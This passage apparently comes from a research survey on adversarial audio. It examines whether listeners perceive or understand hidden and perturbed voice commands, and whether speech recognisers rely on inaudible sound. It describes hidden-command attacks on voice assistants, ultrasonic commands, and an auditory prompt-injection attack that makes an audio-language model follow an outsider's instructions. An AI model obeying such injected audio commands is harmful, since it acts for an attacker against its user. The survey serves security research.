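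Those listeners had never heard the original, and people are used to music of poor quality. Several who noticed something described it as poor quality, such as a bad Skype connection or heavy compression. One person heard birds in the background. Yakura and Sakuma conclude that the perturbations sound like mere noise and are "almost unnoticeable", but the second description is hard to reconcile with the 44% of all answers that report something abnormal. They played no unaltered music for comparison, so some of these reports may not have been caused by the perturbation.

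They also cite an earlier Mechanical Turk test by Yuan and colleagues, who hid commands in songs. Only 2.2% of listeners thought the lyrics had changed, but about 65% noticed abnormal noise. Reporting only the first figure would suggest that almost nobody heard anything unusual.

### Ratings and claims in 2026

The gap between what people understand and what a model outputs is easy to see in current recognisers. Zhang and colleagues attacked speech tokenizers, the components that encode speech for a language model, with perturbations meant only to spoil the transcript, not to produce a target phrase. On a set of English recordings, the perturbations raised the average word error rate of seven recognisers from 2.3% to 60%, though none of the seven had been used to compute them. Slightly stronger random noise raised the rate only to 4.9%, so the errors came more from the perturbation's particular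 shape than from its strength.

Zhang and colleagues then asked 20 people to rate clips against the originals from 0 to 5. For comparison, they included two earlier methods.

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Sound quality | Words | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 17.6 dB | 3.01 ± 0.28 | 4.32 ± 0.19 | 3.87 ± 0.25 |
| E2E-VGuard | 12.9 dB | 2.67 ± 0.21 | 4.29 ± 0.17 | 3.98 ± 0.20 |
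| AudioShield | −2.4 dB | 2.63 ± 0.30 | 3.32 ± 0.31 | 1.66 ± 0.33 |

(The ratios are averages over the English recordings from which the researchers drew the clips.)

A quality rating of 3.01 means that people heard the change. Zhang and colleagues aim for noise that doesn't interfere with normal use of the recording, "rather than true imperceptibility", and compare its level to the noise in a café or street. They count noise as acceptable if the rating is above 3, a standard taken from earlier work on protecting voices. The average only just meets that standard, and its confidence interval runs from 2.73 to 3.29. They report no ratings for the unaltered recordings, and the clips came from only four originals.

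The ratings for words are less informative because the questionnaire displayed the text of each sentence. Reading a sentence makes noisy speech much easier to follow, and people who know what a speaker is saying are poor judges of whether they would have understood it without the text. Schönherr and colleagues used a better test by giving listeners a blank text box. The table still shows that neither kind of rating predicts the other well. The first two methods scored almost the same for words, but listeners rated the second lower for quality.

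*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* makes a more ambitious claim in its title, that the injection is imperceptible. In this attack, an outsider alters a recording that a user then gives to a voice assistant, perhaps to transcribe or summarise, and the alteration makes the assistant follow the outsider's instructions. Since the user may be listening, the paper requires the altered audio to be perceptually indistinguishable from the original. That is a claim about listeners, but the paper evaluates stealth only with the computed measures already mentioned.

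The echo that the attack adds suits a weaker claim, that the altered recording is plausible in Travers and colleagues' sense. A person who compares the recording with the original may well hear the echo, but someone who hears it alone has little reason to find it odd. A test like theirs would suit this claim well, provided some of the unaltered clips had natural echo.

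## What people understand in commands made to sound like noise

Papers on the security of voice assistants often state as fact that people cannot understand obfuscated commands. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), for instance, describes them as noise that a speech recogniser recognises correctly but humans do not understand. Most of the evidence comes from listeners who tried to write down the words and failed, which does not rule out partial understanding.

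### Transcription tests in 2015 and 2016

In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues obfuscated five commands for Google's voice assistant and asked people on Mechanical Turk to transcribe them. The instructions warned that the clips might be hard to understand and asked for a best guess. Each person heard four different commands, could replay them, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Some of the commands were clean, for comparison.

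Vaidya and colleagues scored each answer by counting the speech sounds one would have to change, add or remove to get the correct command, then dividing by the number of sounds in the command. A perfect answer scores 0. More than 95% of the answers to the clean "OK Google" were perfect. The median score for the obfuscated version was 1, the same as for a blank answer.

Vaidya and colleagues print the raw answers in an appendix, and these are more informative than the scores. Only nine of the roughly 120 answers listed for the obfuscated "OK Google" are right. Many of the others are nonsense, such as "cookie coo coo", but about 20 of the wrong answers begin with "OK" or "okay", so those listeners had probably heard part of the command. People did much better with a command to call a phone number, with the last seven digits right in about 60% of the listed answers. Most listeners missed at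 least one of the three fives before those digits, but they also missed them in the clean recording.

Vaidya and colleagues chose difficult clips, partly from listeners' feedback, so these results probably overstate how hard such clips are to understand. But they also describe their test as a best case for human understanding, because a victim would hear the command once, without warning, and possibly in a noisy place.

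Carlini and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, published a larger study in 2016. Some of their clips worked on smartphones. Others, which were harder to understand, worked on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser that does not use a neural network. Listeners again wrote down the words, and nobody heard both the clean and the obfuscated version of the same command. Four of the researchers then judged whether each answer had the right meaning, without knowing which version the listener had heard.

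The share of answers with the right meaning varied greatly between the smartphone commands:

| Command | Clean | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 87% | 94% |

Carlini and colleagues thought the obfuscated "call 911" was unintelligible when they chose it. They suggest that American listeners may have recognised it because the phrase is so common.

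For the obfuscated Sphinx clips, the judges accepted only 1 of 377 answers, which Carlini and colleagues reported as 0%, compared with 74% for clean speech. Under a looser rule that required only half of the speech sounds in an answer to be right, 10% of the answers to obfuscated clips passed, compared with 97% for clean ones.

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether people recognized the Sphinx clips as speech. They placed an obfuscated phrase between two ordinary spoken ones and asked listeners to transcribe the recording. Only 24% tried to transcribe the middle phrase, and the researchers concluded that most listeners "believed our audio was not speech". That conclusion doesn't follow, because listeners who hear a garbled voice but can't make out any words may also leave the phrase out. The researchers didn't ask listeners what they thought the sound was.

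### The 2019 clips, which had no listening test

In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019), Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues also claimed that people could not understand their clips. A recogniser discards much of the detail in a waveform during its first processing steps, so two recordings can sound very different and still give the later steps nearly the same numbers. The researchers made about 20,000 clips that sounded distorted to people but kept the information the recognisers use. Some of these clips worked on each of ten speech recognisers and two systems that identify speakers.

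Abdullah and colleagues did not run a listening test. They narrowed down the clips by distortion strength, and suggest that an attacker can then listen to the remaining ten or so and pick the one that sounds worst. They criticise the 2016 study for using Mechanical Turk, because its researchers could not control the listeners' age, first language, hearing, equipment or surroundings. They argue that a small study of their own would only add anecdotes to what research on hearing has already established.

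The 2016 study included clean speech to help account for differences between listeners. Poor headphones or a noisy room would have lowered the scores for clean phrases too. These problems cannot explain the drop from 74% for clean phrases to 0% for the noise-like commands, because people with similar equipment heard both kinds of clip.

General research on hearing is also a weak substitute for testing particular clips. It supports the prediction that fast or broken-up speech will be harder to follow, but doesn't establish how much harder. The researchers can't rely on their own listening either, as the "call 911" command had shown three years earlier. Lepori and Firestone cite the 2019 clips as an example of attacks that still sound like speech.

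The 2019 study shows that recognisers can be insensitive to differences that are obvious to people. This is the reverse of a recogniser using sound that people cannot hear.

### Easier questions about the Sphinx clips

Lepori and Firestone thought transcription tests might miss much of what people understood. To make their new clips as difficult as possible, they used the 2016 method for Sphinx, which had produced the clips that were hardest to understand, and left out an adjustment that helps clips work over a loudspeaker.

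Their clips were as hard to transcribe as the originals. In one test, 100 people heard either obfuscated or clean versions of five phrases, playing each clip once, and correctly transcribed 0.6% of the obfuscated clips and 97% of the clean ones. Another 100 people, who could replay the clips as often as they liked, got 0% and 99.1% right.

Lepori and Firestone ran five preregistered experiments, each with 100 recruits, that asked less of listeners. They told the listeners a story about a robot that had hidden English messages in strange-sounding audio. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

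| What listeners did | Listeners analysed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chose which of two clips was speech (the other was the same clip reversed) | 56 | 70.6% |
| The same, in a replication | 73 | 63.8% |
| The same, with the five clips from 2016 | 83 | 68.9% |
| Heard one clip and said whether it was speech | 83 | 62.2% |
| Chose the missing last word of a phrase | 70 | 67.6% |
| The same, with the options hidden until the clip ended | 77 | 67.8% |
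| The same, counting only clips played once | 70 | 69.8% |
| Chose the answer to a spoken sum | 80 | 64.6% |

All of these scores are significantly above chance (p < 0.001). In the first experiment, 93% of the listeners were right more often than wrong, as were 91%, 79% and 82% in the second, third and fifth. The scores therefore don't seem to come from a few people with exceptional hearing.

#### Speech or reversed speech

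A listener can easily tell speech from a hiss without understanding anything, so the choice of comparison sound matters. Lepori and Firestone used each clip as its own control by playing it backwards. The reversed clip has the same length, loudness and frequencies as the original but no longer follows the patterns of English.

Reversed clips are not a perfect match for the originals, because natural sounds tend to start sharply and fade slowly, and reversing a clip reverses this pattern. Lepori and Firestone point out that listeners could have used that difference to tell the clips apart without hearing a single word. The comparison may also be too strict, because reversed speech can still sound like a voice. Listeners may have heard a voice in both clips and been unsure only which one was English.

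The replication score of 63.8% is probably the better estimate for ordinary listeners. In the first run, Lepori and Firestone excluded 44 of the 100 recruits, many perhaps only because they forgot which button to press when they heard a tone. For the replication, they added reminders and kept 73. The two scores differ by about 2.8 standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The first run may have kept an unusually careful group.

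The result for the 2016 clips answers the objection that the new clips might simply have been clearer than the old ones. For this test, Lepori and Firestone recruited people on Prolific, another website for paid studies. They made the old clips louder and cut some of the silence after each command, which made the listening conditions a little better than in 2016 but left the words just as distorted.

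Choosing between two clips requires only that one sounds more like speech than the other, so Lepori and Firestone also played the clips one at a time. Listeners correctly labelled 63.0% of the forward clips and 61.5% of the reversed ones. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, between the 0.5 and 0.8 from the two runs of the paired test. People seem to have been about equally sensitive in both designs, and the lower percentage for single clips mostly reflects the harder task.

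#### Finishing a phrase

To test whether people understood any words, Lepori and Firestone removed the last word from 20 well-known phrases. A listener might hear "it is no use crying over spilled" and then choose between "milk" and "medicine". The wrong option was always the ending of another phrase in the experiment, so both words were equally plausible as endings. Listeners had to connect one of them to something in the clip.

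However, the options could have helped listeners understand the clip. Someone who understood nothing at first might see "medicine", think of "laughter is the best medicine", play the clip again and hear those words. In the next experiment, Lepori and Firestone therefore hid the options until the clip had finished. They also planned a separate analysis of the trials in which the listener did not replay it. Accuracy on those trials was 69.8%, so people did not need to hear the clip again with the options in mind.

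This control addresses the objection well, but the 69.8% doesn't measure how well people would do if they could hear every clip only once. Listeners chose when to replay clips, and they probably did so less often when they had already understood something. The single-play trials may therefore include a larger share of easy clips.

Each ending also appeared twice, once as the right answer and once as the wrong one. A listener who was sure about "spilled milk" could have ruled out "milk" when it came up again, and so answered two questions correctly after understanding only one phrase. This would not help someone who understood nothing, and few people may have noticed the pattern.

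#### Solving a sum

A listener who recognised just one word, such as "crying", might be able to choose "milk". Lepori and Firestone wanted nearly every word to matter, so they used arithmetic problems such as "six minus two", with numbers and answers from 0 to 9. Listeners saw two possible answers after the clip played.

Even here, a listener might do well by catching only part of the sum. Suppose the clip is "nine minus five", the listener hears only "minus", and the options are 4 and 9. Only one subtraction of single digits gives 9 ("nine minus zero"), while several give 4, so 4 is the sensible guess. Similarly, a listener who hears only "plus" should guess the larger number.

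Lepori and Firestone therefore looked separately at the trials in which this strategy gives the wrong answer, namely additions where the smaller option was correct and subtractions where the larger option was correct. If people had relied on the strategy, they would have scored below 50% on these trials. They scored 67.8%, slightly higher than their average for all trials.

The analysis also accounts for listeners who catch only one of the numbers. Hearing "seven plus" rules out any answer below 7, which can be enough to choose between 3 and 8. In the addition trials that Lepori and Firestone selected, the wrong option is always larger than the right one, so this lower limit can't rule it out. In the subtraction trials, the wrong option is always smaller, so an upper limit can't rule it out either. People must therefore have understood most or all of the problem at least some of the time.

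### How much people understood

Lepori and Firestone clearly refute the claim that these clips are meaningless noise to people. Their scores don't mean that people understood most of what they heard, though. Suppose that a listener either knows the answer or guesses. The share of clips for which the listener knows it is then

share known = 2 × proportion correct − 1

The formula gives about 35% for the phrases and about 29% for the sums. These are rough estimates, because the formula assumes that listeners either understood the speech or didn't, while many probably had a vague impression that made one answer a little more likely. Clean speech would have given scores near 100% on all of these tasks.

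People can therefore succeed at the easy tasks and still fail to transcribe the commands. A person may have heard "crying" and perhaps "over", which is enough to choose "milk" but not to write down the sentence. Lepori and Firestone suggest that a better analysis of written answers might also have detected this partial understanding. The 2015 listeners who wrote "okay cool cool" for "OK Google" are an example.

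Several features of the material made the tasks easier. The phrases were idioms, famous quotations and familiar sequences, so one or two words could bring the whole phrase to mind. The 20 phrases with missing endings were also those that listeners had most often classified correctly as speech or non-speech in the previous experiment, so the 67.6% applies to roughly the clearest third of the original 54 phrases rather than to a typical clip. Lepori and Firestone did not select the sums in this way, but listeners knew that each sum contained only digits and "plus" or "minus", which left only 110 possibilities.

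Lepori and Firestone defend the familiar phrases by arguing that real commands are familiar too. The 2016 study used "take a picture" and "text 12345", and an attacker would also need common words such as "call" or "unlock". This is a fair reply on the security question, but it is less helpful for comparing what people and recognisers can get from the sound alone, because the listeners also used their knowledge of English.

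Lepori and Firestone also do not report running Sphinx on their new clips. They argue that they didn't need to, because the method for making the clips already contains a model of Sphinx. That is reasonable, but in 2016 the method worked for a little over 90% of phrases, so Sphinx may also have failed to recognize a few of the new clips. The five clips from 2016 avoid this problem, but Lepori and Firestone used them only to test whether people could tell speech from reversed speech. Nobody seems to have tested whether people can extract meaning from them.

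One limitation is the use of Sphinx, which matches a short summary of each frame of sound against stored statistics for every speech sound. Neural networks have since replaced this approach. Lepori and Firestone think that using Sphinx makes their result more striking, since people showed some understanding of clips made for a system with little resemblance to a brain. But the result is weak evidence about current recognisers, which may depend on different features of speech. If so, clips made for them could be easier or harder for people to understand.

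The experiments weaken the argument that Sphinx recognises speech from cues that mean nothing to people. Listeners could use some of what was left in the clips, so they and Sphinx must have at least some cues in common, or use cues that tend to occur together. But a recogniser that transcribes a whole sentence still gets far more out of the clip than a person who can guess its last word only two times in three.

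### Knowing what to listen for

People understand distorted speech much better when they know what it is supposed to say. Carlini and colleagues noticed this with their own clips, and Lepori and Firestone agree that the message then becomes surprisingly easy to hear. Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017) adds that merely expecting a hidden command probably makes it easier to pick out.

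Demonstrations are misleading because people hear a command more easily once they know its words. A visitor to a web page who reads the command before playing the clip may wonder how anyone could miss it. Researchers who choose clips by ear have the same problem because they already know the words. Listening tests therefore need people who have not seen the text, and every study with listeners described so far in this section used such people.

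However, all of these listeners had help that an unsuspecting victim would not have. The people in the 2015 and 2016 tests knew that they would hear altered speech and earned money for getting it right. Lepori and Firestone's participants knew that there were English messages to find, and most of them chose between two given answers.

Listeners in the single-clip experiment knew that half of the clips contained English. They called 63.0% of the forward clips speech, but also 38.5% of the reversed ones. A person at home has little reason to expect a hidden message and would probably need much stronger evidence before deciding that a noise was speech. As a rough estimate, a listener with the same d′ of 0.6 who called only 5% of the reversed clips speech would recognise about 15% of the forward clips, even without distraction or background noise.

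The estimate covers only telling a command from the same command played backwards. Noticing that something odd is playing is probably much easier. Nextgov compares the clips made for Google's assistant to the voice of a demon, which few people would mistake for a household appliance. Vaidya and colleagues take the opposite view, that offices are full of odd electronic sounds that people ignore, but they did not test it.

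Two later studies of perturbed audio came closer to an unprepared listener:

- For *PhantomSound* (2023), 20 volunteers pretended to talk to a voice assistant while an adversarial perturbation was playing. Most could hear it from a short distance, but fewer than half thought that it was abnormal.
- In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), listeners first said whether a clip was normal, noisy or had speech in the background. Over a loudspeaker, 72% of the answers were "noisy" and 15% "background speech". Listeners recognised about 4% of the commands, even after hearing the clips again.

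Both results suggest that people often hear such a sound without recognizing it as a command. Listeners in the 2024 study understood much more with headphones, though. Their word error rate against the hidden commands was 94% over a loudspeaker but 72% with headphones, so headphone users got at least 28% of the words right. Anyone who claims that people can't understand a command should therefore report what equipment the listeners used.

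A listener may need to understand only part of a command to notice an attack. Lepori and Firestone give the example of a phone owner who hears mostly nonsense but catches "9-1-1" and can guess what the phone is about to do. Even someone who recognises only that the noise is speech could become suspicious and switch the device off. But this depends on the person paying attention, and the experiments can't show how often that happens.

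### Newer clips and perturbed speech

Newer speech recognisers seem more resistant to these attacks than the original targets were. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) repeated the 2016 and 2019 methods on newer systems. When a loudspeaker played the clips, Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana recognised only a few. The survey also reports that the clips were still partly intelligible to people, but it based this on STOI, the computed measure discussed earlier, not on tests with listeners.

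Researchers have since made obfuscated commands that work on newer commercial systems. For *ALIF* (2024), volunteers rated how intelligible such clips were from 0 to 4 and then tried to transcribe them. The average rating was only 1.0, but the listeners were judging their own understanding, and Lepori and Firestone's results are a good reason not to treat that rating as the limit of what they could extract. No one seems to have published a forced-choice test like theirs for these clips, or any listening test of obfuscated commands made for a model from 2025 or 2026. Lepori and Firestone's experiments also seem to have no independent replication or published reply.

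Lepori and Firestone do not claim that people can understand every kind of adversarial audio. They used one method and one recogniser, and they say that people will not understand ultrasonic commands. They attribute this to the limits of the ear, not to a deep difference in how people and machines process speech. They expect the target phrases in perturbed speech, including the recordings by Carlini and Wagner and by Qin and colleagues, to be particularly hard to make out, but note that people can still hear that something has changed.

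Their result probably will not carry over to target phrases. An obfuscated command keeps some of the sound pattern of the words that the recogniser transcribes, which a sensitive test could detect, but a perturbation may contain no such pattern. Listeners showed no sign of hearing the target phrases in the tests by Schönherr and colleagues and by Yakura and Sakuma described earlier.

Neither test was as sensitive as Lepori and Firestone's, though. A stricter test would play a perturbation on its own and ask the listener to choose between its target phrase and another one. A score above 50% would show that people can hear some trace of the target phrase in the perturbation.

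## The argument that models use sound people do not hear

Some researchers see perturbed speech as a sign that speech recognisers depend on sound people cannot hear. Eisenhofer and colleagues write that recognisers use every available signal, including inaudible ones. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues suggest that models may learn aspects of speech that people generally do not perceive but that are crucial to the models' accuracy.

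Such statements can contain three different claims, and each is harder to establish than the one above it:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity: an inaudible change can alter a model's output | Perturbed speech that the model gets wrong and that listeners cannot tell from the original in a sensitive test |
| Information: the inaudible components of natural speech carry information about the words | A model that learns to recognise words from those components alone and succeeds on new recordings |
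| Dependence: ordinarily trained models use that information | More errors on natural speech after someone removes only the inaudible components, with no other cause for the increase |

Listening tests can show whether a change to a recording is audible, so they bear only on a model's sensitivity to inaudible changes. They cannot show what the inaudible part of an ordinary recording contains or whether a model uses it. All of Qin and colleagues' masked perturbations fooled the recogniser. Listeners could hear at least some of them, but others may have been inaudible. Inaudible changes can therefore probably alter a model's output, but none of the tests described earlier was an equivalence test that could confirm this.

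The claim that sound people do not hear carries information about speech is probably true in a weak sense. When a loud overtone of a vowel masks a faint one, the faint one still varies with the vowel because both come from the same throat and mouth. But it may only repeat information already in the audible overtones.

A model can be sensitive to a sound without depending on it. If a recogniser's training recordings are all silent above 7,000 Hz, training does not constrain how it responds to sound at those frequencies. A faint sound there might therefore change its output, even though it has never used such sounds to recognise a word.

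Testing whether a model depends on sound people do not hear is difficult because filtering out that sound also makes the recording unlike anything in the model's training data, and this alone could cause errors. Researchers can retrain the model on filtered speech, as Eisenhofer and colleagues did, but that mainly shows whether a model can work without the removed sound.

### Non-robust features

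The idea that models rely on patterns people do not notice comes largely from research on images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that perturbations can fool image classifiers because the classifiers have learned patterns that do predict the right answer. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it uses any pattern that helps, whether or not the pattern means anything to a person.

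In their definitions, a feature f turns an input x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to each input:

average of [lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over all δ in Δ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

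Here Δ is the set of allowed changes, usually all those below some size. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. For example, suppose that y · f(x) averages 0.3 and that an allowed change can always move f by 0.5 in either direction. The adversary can then bring the average down to −0.2, so that the feature points to the wrong class on average.

A feature is non-robust if a small change can reverse it, whether or not people can see or hear the feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust image features respond to small but telling parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A comparable feature in speech might be the short burst of noise at the start of a "t", which people hear and use.

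### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues' main evidence is an experiment in which a classifier learns from images that all seem to have the wrong label. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger ones. The experiment has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule (for example, every cat becomes a deer).
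3. Add a small adversarial perturbation that makes the classifier assign the image to the wrong class. To a person, the image looks almost the same as before.
4. Change the image's label to the wrong class.
5. Train a new classifier on these images and test it on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
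| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with wrong labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives the more striking result, because a classifier that learned what people see in those images would call cats deer and get nearly every test image wrong. The new classifier was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned something else from the perturbations that also occurs in natural images of deer.

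*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains why the experiment separates sensitivity from reliance. If the perturbations only exploited a quirk of the first classifier, a large weight on some quantity that carries no information about natural images, the new classifier would learn the same quirk and fail on natural images.

For images, the experiment therefore supports something like the information claim, with "hard for people to notice" in place of "inaudible". It also supports part of the dependence claim, because the first classifier responded to patterns that help classify natural images. But it does not measure how much accuracy an ordinary classifier would lose without those patterns.

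### Objections and replies

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, with replies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the perturbations might contain faint traces of things people can see. When the labels are random, the visible content of the images doesn't help predict them, so a classifier could learn from even a faint trace of the new class. Goh trained a simple classifier on ten provably robust features. After training on the randomly labelled images, it reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10, so leakage could explain a fair part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which seems to be the ImageNet figure.) After training on the images labelled by the fixed rule, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, so leakage does not seem to explain the 43.7%.

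Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain no useful feature at all. He computed perturbations that had to fool one classifier while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting points, still gave the right answer. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule, using both ordinary perturbations and his own:

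| Result | Ordinary perturbations | Nakkiran's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the classifier they were made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fooled a newly trained classifier in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after relabelling, with correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after relabelling, with labels shifted by the rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations worked almost every time, but a new classifier trained on the perturbed images learned nothing from them that helped it classify natural images. It learned only the images' visible content, so it classified cats as deer. A successful perturbation therefore doesn't prove that the model was relying on a useful pattern.

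Nakkiran also built a task with no hidden patterns to find. Each image was all black or all white, with slight random noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand very large changes to these images. But once a neural network had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a change about 90 times smaller fooled it on almost every test image. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the training data.

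Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial perturbations use useful features, so removing a model's bugs will not remove the whole problem. They also noted that classifiers trained under the fixed rule followed the hidden patterns more than the visible content. Nakkiran's repetition supports this only in part. With one way of limiting the size of the perturbation, 33.2% of the answers followed the hidden patterns and 27.3% the visible content, but in the version shown in the table, more answers followed the visible content.

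Later work suggests that both kinds of perturbation are common. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how much each perturbation changed the output of four separately trained copies of the classifier. Many of the smallest perturbations had almost no effect on the copies, which suggests that they exploited a flaw in one model. Above a certain strength, most perturbations changed the copies' output too. If the same is true of speech, the perturbations that people are least likely to hear are also the least likely to reveal anything about useful features. But Crawford and colleagues studied only images, and the size of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether people can hear it.

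Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are. They made images that contained only these features and trained models on them in four ways, one using labels and three using methods that learn from unlabelled images. They measured how well a simple classifier could use what each model had learned, relative to a model trained on natural images. On CIFAR-10, non-robust features scored 31% in the worst of the four cases, and robust features scored 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training and capture little of what an image shows.

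This is a good reason not to think of non-robust features as a hidden part of reality that all models detect. It is a weaker objection to the claim that ordinary classifiers use these features, because a model can depend on a shortcut.

### No relabelling experiment for speech

Nobody seems to have published a version of the relabelling experiment for speech or any other audio. Eisenhofer and colleagues cite the results on images when they argue that recognisers use inaudible signals, but those results cannot show what the inaudible part of a recording contains.

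A speech version could use single spoken commands. A researcher would perturb recordings of "yes" until a model transcribed them as "no", label them "no", train a new model on them and test it on unperturbed commands. If the new model did well, the perturbations would contain patterns that also occur in natural recordings of "no".

Those patterns might still be audible in natural speech, even if every perturbation were inaudible. A perturbation could contain a very faint copy of a cue that is easy to hear whenever someone actually says "no". The researcher would therefore also have to test the new model on natural recordings with their inaudible components removed. If its accuracy stayed the same, the model would have learned an audible cue.

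*Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) is probably the nearest existing work. It uses the theory to explain when perturbations transfer, that is, also fool models they were not made for. If two recognisers have learned the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses these features should fool both.

Targeted perturbations had hardly ever transferred between recognisers before. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, found a transfer rate of 0% for DeepSpeech whatever they changed. Perturbations transferred more often between small models that recognised nine spoken numbers. The rate was 42% between models with identical training, and 99% when the models chose one label for the whole recording instead of producing a sequence of characters. The rate fell to 4% with longer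 phrases.

Olivier and colleagues found much more transfer between recognisers with self-supervised pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict hidden parts of unlabelled recordings. They made 85 perturbed recordings with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB and played them to 12 other recognisers. The score was 100% minus the word error rate against the target phrase:

| Recognisers | Score |
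|---|---|
| Six pretrained on the same or similar recordings | 50% to 81% |
| Two pretrained on other collections | about 20% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6% to 8% |

Olivier and colleagues suggest that a whole target sentence depends on many features at once, so it transfers between two models only if they share most of those features. In a test with five small recognisers, perturbations that only added the word "But" at the start of the transcript transferred 18% of the time. Recognising words requires only some of the features in speech, and different models may learn different ones. A model that has to predict the recording itself must learn many more, so it shares more features with other models trained to do the same.

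This explanation is plausible, but Olivier and colleagues call it a hypothesis and say that the overlap between features would be difficult to measure. It also does not establish whether the shared features are inaudible. Zhang and colleagues' perturbations also transferred between recognisers, and listeners could hear them. Self-supervised pretraining might well encourage a model to represent inaudible details, since it rewards predicting the sound whether or not those details help to identify words. Even so, the model's transcripts might not depend on them.

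### Other explanations for speech

Crawford and colleagues list other proposed causes of vulnerability, including the large number of values in each input, overfitting, and the tendency of networks to behave almost like a weighted sum over small changes. Two of these combine into a simple explanation of why tiny changes can have large effects. Suppose that a model's score for a word is a weighted sum of n samples, that every weight has size w, and that someone changes every sample by ε. If each change has the sign that raises the score, the total effect is

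n × ε × w

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical effect is only

√n × ε × w

One second of sound has 16,000 samples, so the coordinated change has about 126 times the effect of random noise with the same energy. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that random noise did far less damage than a slightly weaker perturbation. Real recognisers are not weighted sums, so the figure only illustrates the principle.

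This calculation does not require the model to use inaudible information. Even if all the weights detected audible cues, the perturbation would still work by shifting thousands of samples slightly in the right direction. The calculation is also compatible with the theory of non-robust features, because it does not explain why the weights have the values they do.

#### Expectations about language

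Recognisers also use what they have learned about likely sentences, so a slight change in the sound might lead them to choose the wrong word when two fit almost equally well, and that word would then affect the choice of the next. The decoder would therefore amplify small acoustic changes, and this effect could be larger in recent recognisers that use a large language model as the decoder.

A separate language model cannot be the whole explanation, because perturbations also work on models without one, such as DeepSpeech. But DeepSpeech may still have learned something about likely letter sequences from its training transcripts. A better test would compare recognisers that share an audio encoder but have different decoders.

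The "language model priors" in the subtitle of *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) belong to the attacker. The attacker uses a language model to predict the speaker's next words and prepares a perturbation before they are spoken. Under the best conditions, this raised a recogniser's word error rate from about 2% to 36%. The experiments show that predicting the speech helps the attacker, but they provide little evidence about whether the recogniser's own priors cause its errors.

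#### Unfamiliar inputs

Perturbed speech may also cause errors simply because it is unlike anything in the model's training data. If so, training on very varied recordings might make a model harder to fool. Whisper was trained this way and handles unfamiliar recordings and random noise well, but *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) reports that adversarial perturbations fooled every size of Whisper on most inputs. Against untargeted attacks, it was no more robust than earlier models.

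This counts against the simplest version of the explanation. An adversarial perturbation could still differ from anything in even varied training data, because natural noise is unlikely to push thousands of audio samples in exactly the direction that changes the output. If that is the cause, the model's mistake shows how it behaves on unfamiliar input, not which cues it uses for ordinary speech.

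### Ultrasonic commands

A voice assistant can obey commands played as ultrasound, which nobody nearby hears, because the microphone distortion mentioned earlier creates audible frequencies before the signal reaches the model. When two tones reach a device that distorts sound in this way, its output also contains a tone at the difference between their frequencies. Tones at 30,000 and 31,000 Hz, both far above the range of human hearing, produce one at 1,000 Hz, which anyone with normal hearing could detect.

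A suitable mixture of ultrasonic frequencies produces difference tones that add up to speech. The recogniser receives a recording of that speech in the audible range, and a person who played the recording would probably hear the command too. The ultrasound itself never reaches the model, because the model's input stops at 8,000 Hz.

Ultrasonic commands therefore show a difference between ears and microphones. They are a security problem, but very weak evidence that recognisers extract words from inaudible sound.

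### Sound that people hear but do not need

Much of the evidence offered for the claim that models depend on sound people do not hear concerns sound that people can hear but do not need to understand speech. The abstract of *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* describes aspects of speech that people generally do not perceive, but Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues set out to test a hypothesis about components that are "non-essential for human comprehension".

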